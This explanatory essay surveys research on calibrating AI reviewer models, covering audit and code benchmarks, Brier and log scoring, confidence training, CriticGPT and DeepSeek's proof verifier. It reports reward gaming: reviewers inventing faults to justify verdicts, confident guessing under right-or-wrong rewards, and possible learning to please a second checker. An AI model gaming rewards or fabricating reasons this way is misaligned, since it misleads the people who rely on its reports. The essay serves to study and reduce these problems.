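To find out whether a reviewer model's doubts are accurate, testers need items with known answers. For *FinVerBench*, Panda (2026) took the published accounts of 43 large American companies and made faulty copies by changing one figure in each, so that, for example, the profit on one statement no longer matched the profit on another. Panda gave the models a checklist of relationships to verify and scored them on 62 faulty sets of accounts and 43 clean ones, leaving out cases in which the altered figure did not appear in the prompt.

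Nine of the 14 complete runs flagged 95–100% of the clean accounts. Such a reviewer is nearly useless, even if it catches every faulty set. Given 1,000 sets of accounts, 50 of them faulty, it would raise about 950 flags. About 5% of those would be right, which is no better than picking accounts at random.

One model, Claude Sonnet 4, caught all 62 errors and raised no false alarms in 43 attempts, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%. When Panda rounded the figures as published accounts do, which can hide small errors, the model caught 79% of the errors and still raised no false alarms.

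Two much older models had already avoided false alarms on a similar task. *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 flagged every faulty statement and no correct one. The models could compare the company's statements with its transactions, and GPT-4 had generated both the transactions and the errors, which may have made the errors easy to spot. The result suggests that over-flagging depends heavily on the evidence and instructions a model receives. Although GPT-4 flagged every faulty statement, on those with a single error it got through every stage, from identifying the error to citing the accounting rule and correcting the table, only about 4% of the time.

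Models can also doubt too little. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on real cases in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission had taken enforcement action. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recognized all 34 of management's explanations of company performance as misleading when it was also given the company's original and corrected figures. It flagged only about 4% of 294 misleading passages when it was given just management's discussion of the results. The best model tested, a version of Qwen, flagged 24.5%.

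The 34 correct answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because every item in the benchmark was misleading and the test therefore couldn't measure false alarms. The corrected figures may also have been a strong hint that something was wrong, regardless of the explanation. The 4% result is easier to excuse, because many of these passages misled readers by leaving something out, and a reviewer who sees only the passage can't know what is missing. A human auditor in that position would ask for the figures, but the test did not allow this.

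In another experiment, free versions of ChatGPT also readily accepted claims. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* describes how Mesut Cicek and colleagues asked ChatGPT to judge hypotheses in 2024 and again in 2025, with similar overall accuracy both times. According to The Brighter Side's *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT*, it recognized only 13.6% of the false hypotheses in 2024 and 16.4% in 2025. This tested what the model accepts as true, which isn't the same as reviewing evidence. Still, Panda's nine runs don't show that language models are suspicious by nature. Models flagged almost everything when given a checklist of possible errors, but almost nothing when given a bare statement.

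Panda calls the over-flagging a failure of calibration, but mostly uses the word to mean how readily models raise a flag. To test whether stated probabilities match error rates, models must give probabilities for items with known answers. The models Richard Wang tested rated the risk of misstatement from 0 to 100, but those ratings can't be checked because there was no correct answer to compare them with.

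### Asking for faults in computer code

Code is convenient for testing reviewers because running a program can show whether it works. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) assembled more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one. Five models had to judge whether each program met its written requirements, without running it. Under one prompt, the models had to answer only yes or no. Under a second, they also had to explain their answer. Under the fullest, they had to give a verdict and, if it was no, an explanation and a corrected program.

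The table shows results on MBPP, the largest of the three sets of tasks. Here a hit means rejecting a faulty program, and a false alarm means rejecting a correct one.

| Model | Verdict only: hits | Verdict only: false alarms | d′ | Fullest prompt: hits | Fullest prompt: false alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 36% | 2.15 | about 100% | 88% | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90% | 35% | 1.66 | 92% | 40% | 1.69 |
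| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 59% | 1.29 | 95% | 62% | 1.29 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 95% | 61% | 1.34 | 96% | 74% | 1.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 75% | 1.14 | 98% | 88% | 0.89 |

The fullest prompt made every model reject more programs, both correct and faulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5's d′ did not change, so the prompt only lowered its threshold for rejecting programs. Gemini's d′ did not clearly improve either, and the two smallest models may have got worse. (d′ cannot be calculated for a hit rate of 100%.) GPT-4o caught about 19 more faulty programs and rejected 267 more correct ones, or 14 for each extra catch. The invented scandals course produced a similar ratio, with 19 false alarms per catch.

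Asking only for an explanation had less consistent effects. It doubled GPT-4o's false alarm rate to 74% but reduced Mistral's from 61% to 48%, though Mistral also missed slightly more faults. Asking for a fix raised false alarms in most cases, perhaps because it implies that something needs fixing.

A model that rejects a correct program and has to explain why must invent a fault. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 such explanations. Of these, 48% claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. Another 14% cited requirements that the task did not contain, 13% alleged mistakes at boundary values, and 12% misread the requirements. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Invented faults take up more of a programmer's time than vague doubt does, because the programmer has to check each one.

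The models also often gave the wrong reason for rejecting a faulty program. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly rejected a program, its explanation identified the right type of fault in 58–75% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. A hit rate counts every correct rejection as a success, even if the explanation is wrong and might lead a programmer to repair the wrong line.

Half the programs in this test were faulty. Under the shortest prompt, 61% of Claude's rejections on MBPP were correct, but that share would fall to about 8% if only 5% of programs were faulty. The models tested are at least a generation old, and current ones may reject correct code less often. The comparison between prompts is more likely to hold for newer models than the rates are, but it should be repeated on them.

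Jin and Chen reduced false alarms by running both the original program and the model's proposed fix. If the original passed the tests, their system generally overturned the model's rejection of it. On MBPP, Claude's false-alarm rate fell from 61% to 27% while its hit rate stayed at about 94%, which raises d′ from 1.3 to 2.2. Unlike a change of wording, running the programs adds evidence, as a delivery note does when an auditor doubts a sale. But the tests included the benchmark's own, which help define what counts as correct. A reviewer who has those tests needs little judgment, and most real code comes with weaker tests.

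Some designers build the tendency to object into the tool. De Silva, Halloluwa and colleagues (2026), in *Skeptical Chatbot*, adapted GPT-4 to help auditors by prompting them to question evidence. They report that it beat ordinary GPT-4 at detecting red flags on their own benchmark, but give no figures. In one of their example scenarios, the evidence contains no discrepancies and the chatbot's intended response is "Maintain skepticism". That is reasonable advice for an auditor who has just started work, but if the tool never rates the evidence as sufficient, its warnings can't help auditors decide when to stop checking.

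### Suspicions passed from one model to another

A reviewer may also see other reviewers' conclusions, as an audit partner does when reading a junior's notes. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, simulated a supply chain of six companies, each with a model that handled one step and filed a report. In some runs, Arslan inserted a fault at one step, such as a missing record or a quantity that contradicted earlier figures. Another model, the auditor, then had to say whether there was a fault and, if so, where it had entered.

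The auditor mostly repeated problems reported by the models it was supposed to check. In 7,996 fault-free runs where no company's model reported a problem, it never accused a company. But when one of the models raised a false alarm in a fault-free run, the auditor accused a company 34% of the time in one series of runs and 63% in another.

The same dependence on reports made the auditor miss real faults. In one series, none of the reports pointed to the true source in about 60% of the runs with a fault. The auditor found the source in only 4% of those runs, while picking one of the five possible steps at random would have found it in 20%. When the auditor read the original documents instead of the reports, it found the source in 60% of the same runs, so the task was within its ability.

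Arslan then deleted a single clause from each report, the one that named the suspected step, and left the observations in place. Where the suspicions had been wrong, the auditor's accuracy rose from 4% to 45%. Where they had been right, it fell from 71% to 56%. By these figures, deleting the clause pays if the suspicions are wrong more than about a quarter of the time:

41.2 × P(wrong) = 14.7 × (1 − P(wrong)), so P(wrong) = 0.26

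The auditor in these runs was a small version of Qwen, but the deletion also helped two stronger models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, by 8.5 to 39 percentage points. In a second simulation, about software delivery, deleting correct suspicions did no detectable harm, so the break-even point depends on the task.

Audit firms could try the same thing with people. A partner who reads the evidence on the December sale before learning the junior's conclusion would give a more independent opinion, but would lose the benefit of a good junior's advice.

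### Questionnaires and auditor experiments for models

A questionnaire that measures something in people may not measure the same thing in a model. This applies to the Hurtt scale, even though a model can rate its agreement with the 30 statements as easily as a person can. *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) gave models two questionnaires written for people. The models' answers did not fit the three groups assumed by the questionnaire on the role of ethics in business, but the fit was medium to good for the one on green supply chains. Researchers would have to check separately whether models' answers fit the Hurtt scale's six characteristics.

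Even a good fit would not show that a model's answers predict how it reviews. In people, trait scores barely predict skeptical behavior. With models, a few words in a prompt can also change how many items they flag. GPT-4o rejected 36% of correct programs under one prompt and 88% under another, and a single questionnaire score could not predict both rates. A useful study would give many models the scale and then a set of faulty and sound items, and compare the scores with both d′ and the false-alarm rate to see whether models with high scores discriminate better or only flag more.

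Repeating auditor experiments on models is more informative because it tests how the models behave. Wang describes a 2024 working paper by Isack in which GPT-4 took the auditor's place in several experiments. GPT-4 responded as human auditors had in some experiments and differently in others. A firm therefore can't assume that a remedy tested on its staff will have the same effect on its software.

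## Training language models to doubt in proportion to the evidence

Rewording a prompt can change how many items a reviewer model flags, but it doesn't change the model itself. Training does, by adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. In reinforcement learning, developers give the model a task, have it produce several answers, score each one, and adjust the weights to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. They don't explain the aim to the model, so after thousands of rounds it tends to do whatever the scoring rule rewards, including things the developers never meant to reward.

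### What a right-or-wrong reward teaches

Suppose a reviewer model earns 1 point for a correct verdict and nothing for a wrong one, and the furniture maker's December sale has a 10% chance of being a misstatement. Flagging the sale earns 0.1 points on average, and passing it earns 0.9. For any item with a chance p of being faulty, flagging earns an average of p points and passing earns 1 − p, so passing earns more whenever p is below 50%.

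This reward therefore teaches the model to pass any item with less than an even chance of being faulty. Where faults are rare, the model may flag almost nothing. Even if it can distinguish a 45% risk from a 1% risk, it would call both items sound, and a user who sees only the verdicts couldn't tell them apart.

Developers can lower the threshold by penalizing missed faults more heavily. If the penalty for a miss is 29 times the penalty for a false alarm, the model scores best by flagging whenever the risk is above 1 in 30, or 3.3%, the threshold that suited the audit firm in the December example. But a firm with different costs would need a different model. A model that states a probability avoids this, because each user can choose a threshold afterwards. Scoring answers only as right or wrong, however, gives the model no incentive to state an accurate probability. As *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*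 (2026) points out, a reward that depends only on correctness is the same whatever the model's confidence, so nothing in training discourages confident errors.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess therefore never scores worse than saying "I don't know", and it scores better on average if it has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular tests Kalai and colleagues examined graded this way.

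Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and deducting 9 points for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point, answering with confidence c earns c − 9(1 − c) points on average, which is positive only if c is above 0.9. For any confidence threshold t, the matching penalty is t/(1 − t). The arithmetic is correct, but they did not train a model under the new grading to test whether it would guess less.

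The argument was about models that answer questions, but it also applies to models that review files. A reviewing model that writes "I can't tell without the delivery note" scores zero under right-or-wrong grading, even though an auditor with the same file should give the same answer.

### Why a squared-error penalty favors the true belief

The usual remedy is a penalty that the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950 for checking weather forecasts. The reviewer states a probability q that an item is faulty. If the item turns out to be faulty, the penalty is (1 − q)², and if it turns out to be sound, the penalty is q². A reviewer that believes the chance of a fault is p can expect this penalty on average:

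p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The reviewer's answer affects only the term (q − p)², which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the average penalty is lowest when the reviewer reports its true belief. If its belief is 20%, for example, the average penalty is lowest when it reports 20%.

| Stated chance of a fault | Penalty if faulty | Penalty if sound | Average penalty |
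|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. Without the squaring, the rule would not be proper. If the penalty were the plain distance between the stated probability q and the outcome, a reviewer with a 20% belief would expect a penalty of 0.2 + 0.6q, which is lowest at q = 0. The plain distance therefore pushes the model toward saying 0% or 100%, much as right-or-wrong scoring does.

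If one in five of the items that look alike to a model is faulty, the model minimizes its total penalty across them by giving each a 20% chance of being faulty. The training therefore doesn't require the model to have beliefs in any deep sense.

The leftover term, p(1 − p), is the penalty for not knowing whether an item is faulty. A checker can reduce it only by getting better at telling faulty items from sound ones, so the penalty rewards discrimination as well as calibration. In the earlier example of 1,000 sales entries, 50 of them faulty, a checker who states the correct risk for flagged and unflagged entries gets an average penalty of 0.0423 before any course, 0.0449 after the scandals course and 0.0380 after the documents course. A checker who writes "5%" beside every entry gets 0.0475. The penalty therefore correctly ranks the scandals course as worse than no course, although the gaps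 look small because most entries are sound.

The penalty can still mislead as a final grade. The earlier checker who separated the entries perfectly, but answered only "60%" or "40%", gets a penalty of 0.16, far worse than the useless approach of answering "5%" for every entry. This does less harm during training, because the penalty keeps pushing the 60s up and the 40s down.

### Models that learn to judge their own answers

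In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, to answer a question and then state its confidence in the answer. The reward was 1 point for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the appropriate level of confidence depended on the evidence provided.

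Damani and colleagues proved that a model can't increase its average reward by sacrificing accuracy for calibration. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model reports p, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. A model that gave an answer certain to be wrong and reported 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but its reward would be zero.

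The proof fails for another proper rule, the logarithmic one, whose penalty is −ln(q) for a right answer given with confidence q and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. With an even chance of being right, an honest model would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 points, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0. The deliberately wrong answer scores higher on average whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

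*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used the logarithmic rule but avoided this problem. The model, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, first answered a trivia question. The researchers then treated the answer as fixed and applied the reward only to the model's confidence, stated as a whole number from 0 to 10. People who review others' work likewise judge something that is already finished.

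Both studies measured calibration error. They grouped answers by stated confidence, then averaged the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that were right. Damani and colleagues compared their model with one trained on right-or-wrong rewards, and Bani-Harouni and colleagues compared theirs with the same model before training.

| Study and training questions | Error on similar questions, comparison model | Error on similar questions, new reward | Error on new tasks, comparison model | Error on new tasks, new reward |
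|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues: HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Damani and colleagues: mathematics | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues: trivia | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.45 (medicine), 0.28 (common sense) | 0.11 (medicine), 0.29 (common sense) |

On questions like those in training, the new rewards nearly eliminated the error in two of the three cases. The improvement only partly carried over to new tasks. After the HotpotQA training, stated confidence on six other sets of questions was still off by 21 percentage points on average, and the trivia training did not improve calibration on common-sense questions.

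Both models also became better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, the HotpotQA model was more confident in the right one 69% of the time, compared with 50% (chance) for the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards. For the trivia model, the figure rose from 59% to 86%. Neither model lost much accuracy. The HotpotQA model answered 62.1% of questions correctly, compared with 63.0% under right-or-wrong rewards.

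Damani and colleagues also tested whether a prompt could produce the same improvement. When they told the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they stopped the model trained with the new reward from reasoning about uncertainty, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Most of the improvement therefore came from the new reward rather than from reasoning about uncertainty.

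### A judge of another model's work

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested a judge that, unlike those two models, reviews another model's work. Their own company, FuturixAI, built it. The judge reads a mathematics problem and a solution and, without seeing the answer key, gives the probability that the final answer is right. They calibrated it by fitting two numbers to 1,024 solutions written by four other models. They then froze the judge and used its probabilities as the reward for training a much smaller model.

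The small model's solutions changed as it learned, which could have made the judge less reliable. Over 25,600 solutions, the judge's calibration error was 0.074, about half that of an ordinary judge built on the same underlying model. The small model's score on a standard mathematics test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, as much as it did when Agnihotri and Kapoor used the real answers as the reward. A random reward produced almost no gain.

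The judge did worse when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the small model only on problems it usually failed. The judge gave those solutions an average 28% chance of being right, but only 17% were. It was also overconfident about code. When it was more than 90% sure that a program was correct, it was right only 74% of the time. Agnihotri and Kapoor attributed this to the judge reading code without running it, and found that recalibrating it on 100 labeled programs would reduce the error from 0.14 to 0.09.

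Calibration can fail even if nothing changes except how common faults are. Suppose a reviewer learned from a set of items in which half were faulty, and is well calibrated there. An item it rates at 80% has odds of 4 to 1 of being faulty. In accounts where only 5% of entries are faulty, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, so the reviewer should divide its odds by 19:

new odds = 4/19, which is a chance of about 17%

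The reviewer still ranks the items just as well, but when it gives an item an 80% chance of being faulty, the actual chance is now 17%. A user who knows the new fault rate can correct for this with simple arithmetic, but that rate is usually one of the things auditors are trying to find out.

Fixed thresholds have the same problem. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) set thresholds for accepting a model's answers using school arithmetic problems, then applied them to other tasks. For one model, OLMo-3-7B, the target was that at most 34% of accepted answers should be wrong. On a set of logic problems, between 57% and 62% of accepted answers were wrong, depending on the signal used to choose them. This was only slightly lower than the 63% error rate for all its answers. The same model met its target on a set of science questions, where 26% of all its answers were wrong.

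### Reviewers that invent faults

A programmer can't tell from a probability which line to fix, so developers also train reviewer models to describe the faults they find. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes an early example, OpenAI's CriticGPT. The researchers paid programmers to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. The programmers then ranked several critiques of the code, and the researchers trained a version of GPT-4 to write critiques that people would rank highly.

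The programmers could easily tell whether a critique had caught a bug they had planted themselves. On code without planted bugs, they agreed less often about which critique was better, and critics trained only on that code performed much worse.

CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code, but it also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Critiques with more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include false ones. McAleese and colleagues added a setting for critique length, which works like a threshold and let them choose a balance between catching real bugs and reporting false ones. They said they didn't know which balance was best.

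Training also improved the trade-off itself, however. McAleese and colleagues switched off CriticGPT's length setting and compared the model with a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training. On naturally occurring bugs, CriticGPT caught more and raised a smaller share of false complaints. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques invented fewer faults than CriticGPT alone while catching about as many real ones.

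They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first human rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second rater who saw the critique marked the answer down substantially 24% of the time, compared with 6% for second raters without critiques. CriticGPT may have found real faults that the first raters missed, but the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and people who have just read a complaint may be readier to agree with it.

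OpenAI's later code reviewer can look through a whole project and run the code, according to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025). *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the reviewer is needed because models now write more code than people can check thoroughly. OpenAI tuned it to avoid false alarms, even if that meant missing some faults, so that programmers would keep trusting it. ZenML reports that programmers inside the company changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This figure roughly measures how many of the reviewer's doubts were worth raising, but not how many faults it missed.

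### A second checker for the reasons

A reviewer rewarded only for its verdicts gets full credit for a correct verdict even if it invents the reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, where they trained a model at the Chinese company DeepSeek to judge mathematical proofs. Experts had scored each proof as 0 (fatally flawed), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors) or 1 (complete). The model had to list the proof's faults and predict the score, and its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the experts'. It could therefore get the full reward for a flawed proof by predicting the correct score and making up the faults.

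Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker on expert ratings of the first model's reviews, to judge whether the reported faults existed and whether they justified the score. They multiplied the original reward by the second checker's rating, so a correct score based on imaginary faults received little reward. The average quality of the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

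The second checker produced the ratings behind those two figures, so the reviewer may partly have learned to write what that checker rates highly. The scores were no more accurate than before, so the gain was in the reasons, which still helps a good deal when a user has to investigate every reported fault. The reward also uses the absolute difference between the reviewer's score and the correct one, which isn't a proper scoring rule. A reviewer that gives a proof a 60% chance of being complete and a 40% chance of being fatally flawed maximizes its expected reward by scoring it 1, which doesn't show the 40% doubt.

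Reviewing a review was easier than reviewing a proof. Shao and colleagues also found that a model asked to write and assess a proof in a single response tended to call it correct, even when the separate reviewer easily found flaws. They had to train the proof writer to assess its own work by rewarding it for reporting its errors.

Several projects took up the idea in 2026. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) used a second checker to train a model that judges images. But *Counsel* (2026) notes that many developers still reward judges only for the final verdict. It offers human ratings of critiques to help train second checkers. In work closer to auditing, *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) trained a small model to catch figures that another model had misquoted from a table, partly on errors that a program had inserted. Its reinforcement learning stage rewarded only the verdict.

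### What happens when the training examples are mostly faulty

In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed DeepSeek's approach further for university-level proofs. After each addition to their reviewer's training, they measured how often it rejected valid and invalid proofs in a held-out set of 94. One can calculate d′ at each step from their figures, counting the rejection of an invalid proof as a hit.

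| Training so far | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 67% | 35% | 0.85 |
| Reward for the verdict and the reasons | 72% | 34% | 1.00 |
| More expert-marked proofs, mostly faulty | 80% | 43% | 1.01 |
| About 1,200 sound proofs added | 77% | 19% | 1.63 |
| Rejection if any of eight readings rejects | 85% | 21% | 1.86 |

The verdict-only reward mostly made the reviewer more likely to reject proofs. The extra faulty proofs did too, raising the hit rate by eight points and the false-alarm rate by nine, which left d′ unchanged. The invented scandals course had much the same effect on the checker. Adding sound proofs had by far the largest effect on d′.

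Kong and colleagues made the sound proofs by having models repair faulty ones using the experts' corrections. The reviewer therefore saw many pairs of nearly identical proofs, one with a fault and one without, which is much like teaching an auditor how real paperwork differs from fake.

These differences are uncertain. If the 94 proofs were split about evenly between valid and invalid, each d′ has a standard error of roughly 0.3, so the small differences could be due to chance, and the large one is worth retesting on more proofs. The test proofs were new to the reviewer but were the same kind of task, so the experiment doesn't show whether the skill would transfer to other subjects.

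The same study also tested general-purpose models on a larger set of 888 proofs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of invalid proofs and 21% of valid ones, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 38% and 4%. GPT-5.5 scored much higher on Kong and colleagues' combined measure, 76 against 54, but the two models were almost equally good at telling valid proofs from invalid ones, with a d′ of 1.42 for GPT-5.5 and 1.49 for Claude. They differed in how readily they rejected a proof. Newer models have since replaced both, but anyone who compares those models by a single score could still mistake a greater readiness to reject for better discrimination.

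Explaining the errors was a weak point here too. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but it rejected only 55% of the invalid proofs with an explanation that agreed with the experts'.

Other trained reviewers vary in whether they are too trusting or too skeptical. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) collects error rates for models that check answers to mathematics problems. One model accepted 34% of wrong answers and rejected 16% of right ones, while another accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones. The synthesis finds that accepting too much is the more common failing, but developers can't assume that training should always make a model more skeptical.

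### How this compares with training auditors

A course changes an auditor's knowledge and perhaps some habits, and the effect of a mindset exercise may not last beyond the next task. Training a language model changes its weights, and the change lasts until someone retrains the model, although rewording the prompt can still shift its threshold for doubt.

The drawback is that every copy of the model had the same training. The last step in Kong and colleagues' table illustrates this. The reviewer wrongly rejected about 19% of valid proofs in a single reading. If errors were independent across eight readings, about 81% of valid proofs would be rejected at least once. The actual figure was 21%, so the readings mostly contained the same mistakes. That kept false alarms low, but an error in one reading probably recurs in the other seven. Eight auditors from the same firm also share training and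 habits, but probably not to that extent.

Models in training are checked against the right answer much more often than auditors are. Damani and colleagues trained their model on 20,000 questions with known answers, while auditors may never learn of the misstatements they accept. A firm that trained a model on its old audit files would have the same problem as the auditors. Any misstatement that everyone had accepted would be labeled "sound", and even a proper penalty would train the model to accept similar ones.

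DeepSeek's method has a milder version of the same risk. In its last two rounds of training, models supplied all the labels, and a proof counted as complete if they found no genuine fault in many readings. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgment. But if the reviewer consistently overlooked a fault, the flawed proof would go into the next round as an example of good work.

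Supervisors often penalize auditors when a justified doubt leads to no finding, because they tend to judge an inquiry by its outcome. A proper penalty also depends on the outcome, so it does not remove this problem. If a model gives the December sale a 10% risk of being misstated and the sale is genuine, its penalty is 0.01, while a model that gave 0% receives none. The cautious model does better only if a sale is misstated, in which case its penalty is 0.81 instead of 1.

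The penalty is fair on average, but luck can outweigh accuracy over a small number of cases. After ten such sales, there is a 35% chance that none was misstated, in which case the model that gave 0% every time is ahead. After 100 sales, the chance that it is still ahead is about 2%. Training uses many thousands of cases, so luck largely cancels out, but an audit senior may follow up only a handful of serious doubts in a year. Paying auditors by squared error would therefore reward luck for much of their careers, and their supervisors would do better to judge them by what they knew at the time.

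A stated probability does solve another part of the problem, because it separates the doubt from the decision to pay for a check. A firm can compare the model's 10% with its own threshold of 3.3% and order the check. The model loses very little if the check finds no problem. In principle, auditors could also report probabilities and leave the decision to someone else, though a busy manager might discourage high numbers.

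When prohibited items become rarer, baggage screeners require more evidence before flagging a bag and search less thoroughly, sometimes without noticing. A model with fixed weights examines the thousandth sound entry just as it did the first, but it can overestimate the probability of a fault because its estimates reflect how common faults were in training. The model's error is easier to correct, provided someone collects about a hundred new cases with known answers. Models' calibration has only partly carried over to unfamiliar tasks. Hardly any of the auditor experiments tested a new task, so there is no good basis for saying whether auditors or models adapt better.

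### Where the comparison fails

A model's reward in training is less like an auditor's reward than the shared word suggests. An audit senior remembers a good rating and may play safe to protect it. A model's score is a number that a program uses to adjust its weights, and the model doesn't carry a rating into the next case. It also has no fee to protect and doesn't have to face a finance director.

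Most of the model studies also test only judgment. Their models produce a probability or a list of faults, and someone else has to request further evidence, such as a delivery note. OpenAI's code reviewer is an exception because it can test suspect code by running it. Even with a perfectly calibrated model, an audit firm would still depend on staff with deadlines and budgets to act on the model's findings.

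The training tasks also had settled answers, which accounting estimates often lack at the time of the audit. Developers could train on old bad-debt allowances whose outcomes are now known, but a recession would change how many customers pay, so the probabilities the model had learned to state would no longer match the outcomes.

None of these rewards covered how a model responds to disagreement. Wang found that an audit partner's unsupported objection could move a model's estimate, and a model could be well calibrated in its first answer and still change its estimate. Developers could include such objections in training and apply the squared penalty to the answer that follows. If people objected to sound and faulty items equally often, an objection would carry no information, and the model would score best by leaving its probability unchanged. But if partners in the training cases were usually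 right, the same penalty would teach the model to defer to partners even when they were wrong.
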